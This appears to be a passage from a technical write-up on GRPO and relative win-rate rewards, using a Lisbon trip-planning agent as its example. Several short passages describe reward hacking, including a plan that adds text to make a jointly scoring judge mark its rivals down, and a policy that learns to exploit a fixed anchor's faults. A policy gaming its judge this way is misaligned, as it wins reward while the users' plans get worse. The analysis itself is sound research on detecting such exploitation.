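With GRPO's value of $\alpha$, the weight $1-\alpha$ is $K/(K-1)$. An attempt's own value is now its chance of beating a fresh attempt by the current policy, so each update makes attempts with a high chance of winning more likely. A simpler reason the baseline does no harm is that the mean win rate is always 1/2, so GRPO subtracts a constant and the original argument applies after all. The rank rewards in *ArenaFlow* also sum to $K/2$, so the same holds for them.

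A designer usually wants this. The policy should produce better plans than it does now, and an accurate judge's comparisons measure exactly that. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots this way in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and they describe the win rate as a reward model that depends on the policy. The identity also gives a precise meaning to "pairwise preference fitting", Wang and colleagues' term for their objective.

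However, an agent can learn to beat its current policy more often while its average quality falls. Suppose the Lisbon agent books from checked listings half the time, which always gives a plan of quality 0.75. The rest of the time it uses unchecked listings, and the plan is worth 0.8 nine times out of ten but 0 the other time, because the hotel has no lift. Plans from checked listings are better on average, at 0.75 against 0.72, but plans from unchecked listings win 90% of direct comparisons between the two. Against the current policy, which mixes both equally, unchecked plans therefore win 70% of the time and checked plans 30%. Rewarding win rate would train the agent to stop checking even if the judge never erred, whereas rewarding accurate scores would train it to check.

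### Adding a win rate to an absolute reward

The factor $K/(K-1)$ matters little when the win rate is the whole reward, since changing the learning rate can compensate for it. But when a developer adds a win rate to an absolute reward, the factor gives the win rate extra weight relative to the absolute reward.

Suppose a plan's reward is its win rate plus 1 point for staying within the budget. If training maximised this sum as written, overspending would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of winning by 100 percentage points. With GRPO and two attempts, the win rate counts double, so a gain of more than 50 percentage points is enough. The threshold is 75 percentage points with four attempts and 87.5 with eight.

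Overspending also lowers the group's mean reward, because one plan's extra wins are another plan's losses. A developer could therefore see the mean fall while GRPO worked as designed. The factor is easy to remove with Gao and colleagues' unbiased estimator for $\alpha=0$, which credits each attempt with its own reward while holding its rivals fixed. For this reward, the estimator subtracts the other attempts' mean budget score from each attempt's budget score, and 1/2 from its win rate.

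Dividing by the standard deviation can distort the balance much more. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies, rewards each attempt with its pass/fail outcome plus $\lambda$ times a measure of quality. When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, only the quality term varies, so the standard deviation is proportional to $\lambda$ and dividing by it largely cancels $\lambda$. If all four Lisbon plans meet the budget and $\lambda$ is 0.1, GRPO's advantages are still 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as if the win rate were the whole reward. RLOO gives 0.067, 0.022, −0.022 and −0.067, which keeps the small weight the developer chose. *Prism-GRPO* uses RLOO for this reason.

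### A judge that marks plans down beside strong rivals

A judge that scores the whole group together may give plan C a lower score because A and B are better. Suppose it takes a fraction $c$ of the rivals' mean quality off each plan's own quality:

$$r_k=q_k-\frac{c}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}q_j.$$

A better plan now lowers its rivals' scores, so its externality is $-cq$ plus a constant, and GRPO's weight on quality is $1+c/(K-1)$. With four attempts and $c$ = 0.5, the Lisbon plans get 0.62, 0.50, 0.38 and −0.20. Subtracting the mean of 0.325 gives 0.29, 0.18, 0.06 and −0.53, which are 7/6 times the Dr. GRPO advantages from the true qualities. The factor is the same in every group, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it, so a developer doesn't need to correct for such a judge.

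The result depends on the judge basing the deduction on quality. Suppose a plan ends with a paragraph arguing that any itinerary without tram times is unprofessional, and the judge then takes 0.3 off every rival. The plan's RLOO advantage rises by 0.3, as much as if its own score had risen by 0.3. If the judge had scored the plans separately, the paragraph couldn't have affected the rivals' scores. Joint scoring therefore gives the policy one more way to exploit a judge, and GRPO rewards it for doing so.

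### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose a judge prefers plans with good access over plans with checked opening hours, plans with checked opening hours over plans with easy days, and plans with easy days over plans with good access. The policy produces these three kinds of plan 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, respectively.

| Kind of plan | Share of attempts | Chance of beating the current policy |
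|---|---|---|
| Good access | 50% | 55% |
| Checked hours | 30% | 35% |
| Easy days | 20% | 60% |

Easy-day plans do best because they beat the most common kind. As training makes them more common, plans with checked hours start to win more often, then accessible plans, and so on. The policy can keep changing without getting better by any fixed standard.

Gao and colleagues prove that such an update isn't the gradient of any objective. If the policy produces accessible plans more often, plans with checked hours win less often, but if it produces plans with checked hours more often, accessible plans win more often. These effects go in opposite directions, and they would have to be equal if the update were the gradient of a single objective.

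Their proof also covers many judges whose preferences contain no cycles. Call the chance of winning minus 1/2 the margin. With three or more kinds of attempt, a single objective exists only if margins add up, so that A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. With Bradley–Terry strengths of 9, 8 and 7, A's margin over B and B's margin over C are both 0.23, but A's margin over C is 0.38 instead of the 0.46 required. This does little harm, because A beats every alternative more than half the time and so remains the best kind of attempt throughout training. In a full cycle, no kind of attempt remains the best throughout.

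Luck can create cycles between strategies even if the judge orders every pair of finished plans correctly. Suppose each of these strategies produces its three outcomes equally often:

| Strategy | Possible qualities | Mean | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 | Y, 5 times in 9 |
| Y | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | Z, 5 times in 9 |
| Z | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 | X, 5 times in 9 |

Accurate scores would show that the three are equally good on average. Win rates would keep moving the policy from one to another.

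Swamy and colleagues replace the missing objective with the minimax winner, a mix of behaviours that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the three kinds of Lisbon plan, the minimax winner produces each kind a third of the time. They prove that the *average* of the policies over training approaches a minimax winner, provided the learning algorithm meets a standard guarantee on its long-run performance. GRPO applied to a large network has no such guarantee.

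Their experiments show how the average can settle while the policy keeps moving. A simulated four-legged robot had to choose where to stand. Each position lost to positions an eighth of a turn ahead, and in any given direction, positions further from the centre won. The robot learned to stay far from the centre but kept circling. In a simpler problem with three options and cyclic preferences, training on win rates reached the minimax winner almost exactly, while training on a learned scorer usually ended far from it. If one policy clearly beats all others, their method converges on it faster than the general guarantee implies.

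In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a judge that can represent cyclic preferences. The judge compares replies on three learned dimensions, and the method averages each reply's results against the rest of its group. They prove that the advantages sum to zero and conclude that the policy gradient "stays unbiased". Zero-sum advantages don't guarantee this, because the diversity rewards that Gao and colleagues study also have them under GRPO and still produce biased updates. The claim is better supported if it means an unbiased push towards beating the current policy. One reply's win is an equal loss for the other, so the group's mean is always zero and subtracting it has no effect. But this argument doesn't cover the method's division by each group's standard deviation.

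### How Gao and colleagues tested the identity

They first checked the identity exactly by listing every possible group for small sets of answers. The computed updates differed from the formula only by rounding error. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to pick one of four options, so they could read its whole policy from its output probabilities. The reward was the option's quality plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. In all 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula, the four final probabilities differed from the prediction by at most 0.018 in total.

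Unlike win rates, bonuses for being different benefit both plans when they differ from each other. The next table gives the weight of each type of reward in a group of four, relative to the weight of an absolute score.

| Reward | True gradient of the group's mean | Own reward, rivals held fixed | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win rate | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Joint score, $c$ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.17 |
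| Bonus for differing from rivals | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

GRPO gives the bonus a third of its true weight in groups of four attempts and no weight in groups of two. In a group of two, both attempts get the same bonus, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

In one of their larger experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the spread of answers to opinion surveys in different countries, using two attempts per question. With GRPO, the model gave the majority answer almost every time. GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO reduced it to 0.08. On open-ended requests, the untrained model gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers in ten tries. GRPO with two attempts reduced this to 2.7, and Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model answered "23" seven times out of ten.

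These are failures to preserve variety. GRPO's first answer to each open-ended request scored 9.0 for quality, compared with 8.5 for Team-GRPO and 7.6 before training. A family that needs one good Lisbon plan might well prefer the GRPO model. Gao and colleagues didn't train any policy on win rates for quality. In their survey of published methods, they classify the win rates of Wang and colleagues as "harmless alone", which agrees with the algebra but doesn't test it.

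### Training without a measure of progress

The mean win rate stays at 1/2 throughout training, so it cannot show whether the agent is improving. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) notes the same of game-playing agents, whose win rate against themselves is always 50%, and adds that an agent trained this way learns to beat its latest version. *Tournament-GRPO* warns that its reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, uses the curve only to check that the reward computation is working, and relies on outside evaluation to measure performance.

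Relative rewards also can't show that a whole group failed. If all four Lisbon plans book hotels without lifts, a strict judge still produces win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO reinforces the best of them as strongly as it would the best of four excellent plans. A policy that is getting worse can therefore produce the same rewards as one that is improving. If the judge favours confident prose, each version of the policy may beat the last by sounding more confident while its plans get worse.

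Wang and colleagues therefore checked their image generator with three quality measures that were not used in training. The mean aesthetic score, for example, rose from 6.13 to 6.52 after training on win rates, and to between 6.20 and 6.31 after training on absolute scores, depending on which scores they used. All three measures rose, which is evidence of improvement that the win rates couldn't provide.

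Umer and colleagues' system checks the comparisons for problems by tracking how much replies differ on each of the three dimensions. If the differences concentrate on one dimension, perhaps length, the system reduces that dimension's weight and limits how far the policy can move. This may catch a policy that exploits one weakness of the judge, but it wouldn't detect a policy that got worse on all three dimensions equally.

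### Fixed and moving opponents

If every plan is compared with the same stored plan, its reward no longer depends on the other plans in its group. Training then maximises an ordinary expected reward, and subtracting the group mean does not change this objective. *RSPO* (2025), a method that trains a model against itself, defines the preference for one policy over another as linear in each policy. Against a fixed opponent, a policy's win rate is therefore the average of its attempts' win rates. When both sides learn, the target is an equilibrium instead.

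| Opponent | Is the objective fixed? | What the mean reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Other attempts in the group | No | Nothing, as it is always 1/2 |
| The current policy's most probable attempt | No, it changes with the policy | How random attempts compare with the most probable one |
| Recent attempts at the same task | No, but it changes slowly | Whether the policy beats its recent past |
| One stored attempt | Yes | Progress against that attempt |

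The anchors in *ArenaRL* and BRPO reduce the number of comparisons, but they come from the current policy, so they don't provide a lasting standard. Swamy and colleagues keep a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts as opponents, but this works only if the policy keeps repeating the same task, because attempts at different tasks, such as a plan for Lisbon and a plan for Oslo, can't be usefully compared.

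As the policy improves, a fixed anchor eventually stops separating the attempts. If the reward is just a win or a loss and the policy wins half its comparisons, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts have the same result throughout. That share rises to 43% at a 90% win rate and 66% at 95%. *QUEST* had the opposite problem, because its anchor was so strong that its early reports nearly always lost. A developer can replace an anchor that has become too weak, but the win rate then shifts to a new level. Judging some of the same attempts against both anchors shows how the two levels relate.

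With a fixed anchor, the policy may also learn only to exploit that anchor's faults. In the cyclic example, using a plan with checked hours as the anchor would train the agent to produce only accessible plans. An attempt that loses to the anchor may still be acceptable, unless the anchor is itself barely acceptable. A developer who considers C just good enough could therefore store it as the anchor and treat any plan that clearly loses to it as below standard.

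### Keeping an absolute check

Running a verifier before the ranking, as Groupwise Ranking Reward does, prevents a group of failed attempts from producing a winner. Its ranking rewards sum to zero among the attempts that pass, so the group's mean reward is the share that passed. The developer can plot that mean as an ordinary progress curve without extra work. However, the curve covers only what the verifier can check, which for the Lisbon trip is the budget and perhaps the hotel's listed facilities.

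Periodic absolute scoring covers more and doesn't change what the policy learns, because it stays outside the reward. The developer sets aside some tasks and regularly has people or a different judge score new attempts at them. The training run considered earlier produced 76,800 attempts over 600 updates. Scoring one attempt at each of 100 reserved tasks every 50 updates would add 1,200 attempts, or about 1.6%. With 100 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a gradual decline between two checks.

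A developer can also compare the current policy with several saved versions. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* did this with 100 versions of agents playing a form of rock-paper-scissors. In one case, the 34th version had the largest share in the equilibrium mix, so the last version isn't always the one to keep. Swamy and colleagues similarly return the policy that does best on validation data.

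For agents, the safest arrangement is probably to train on relative rewards, use a verifier for any requirement that software can check, and keep the stored anchor and the absolute scores for evaluation. A fixed anchor used only for evaluation can saturate without stopping training, and the policy gets no reward for exploiting the anchor's faults.
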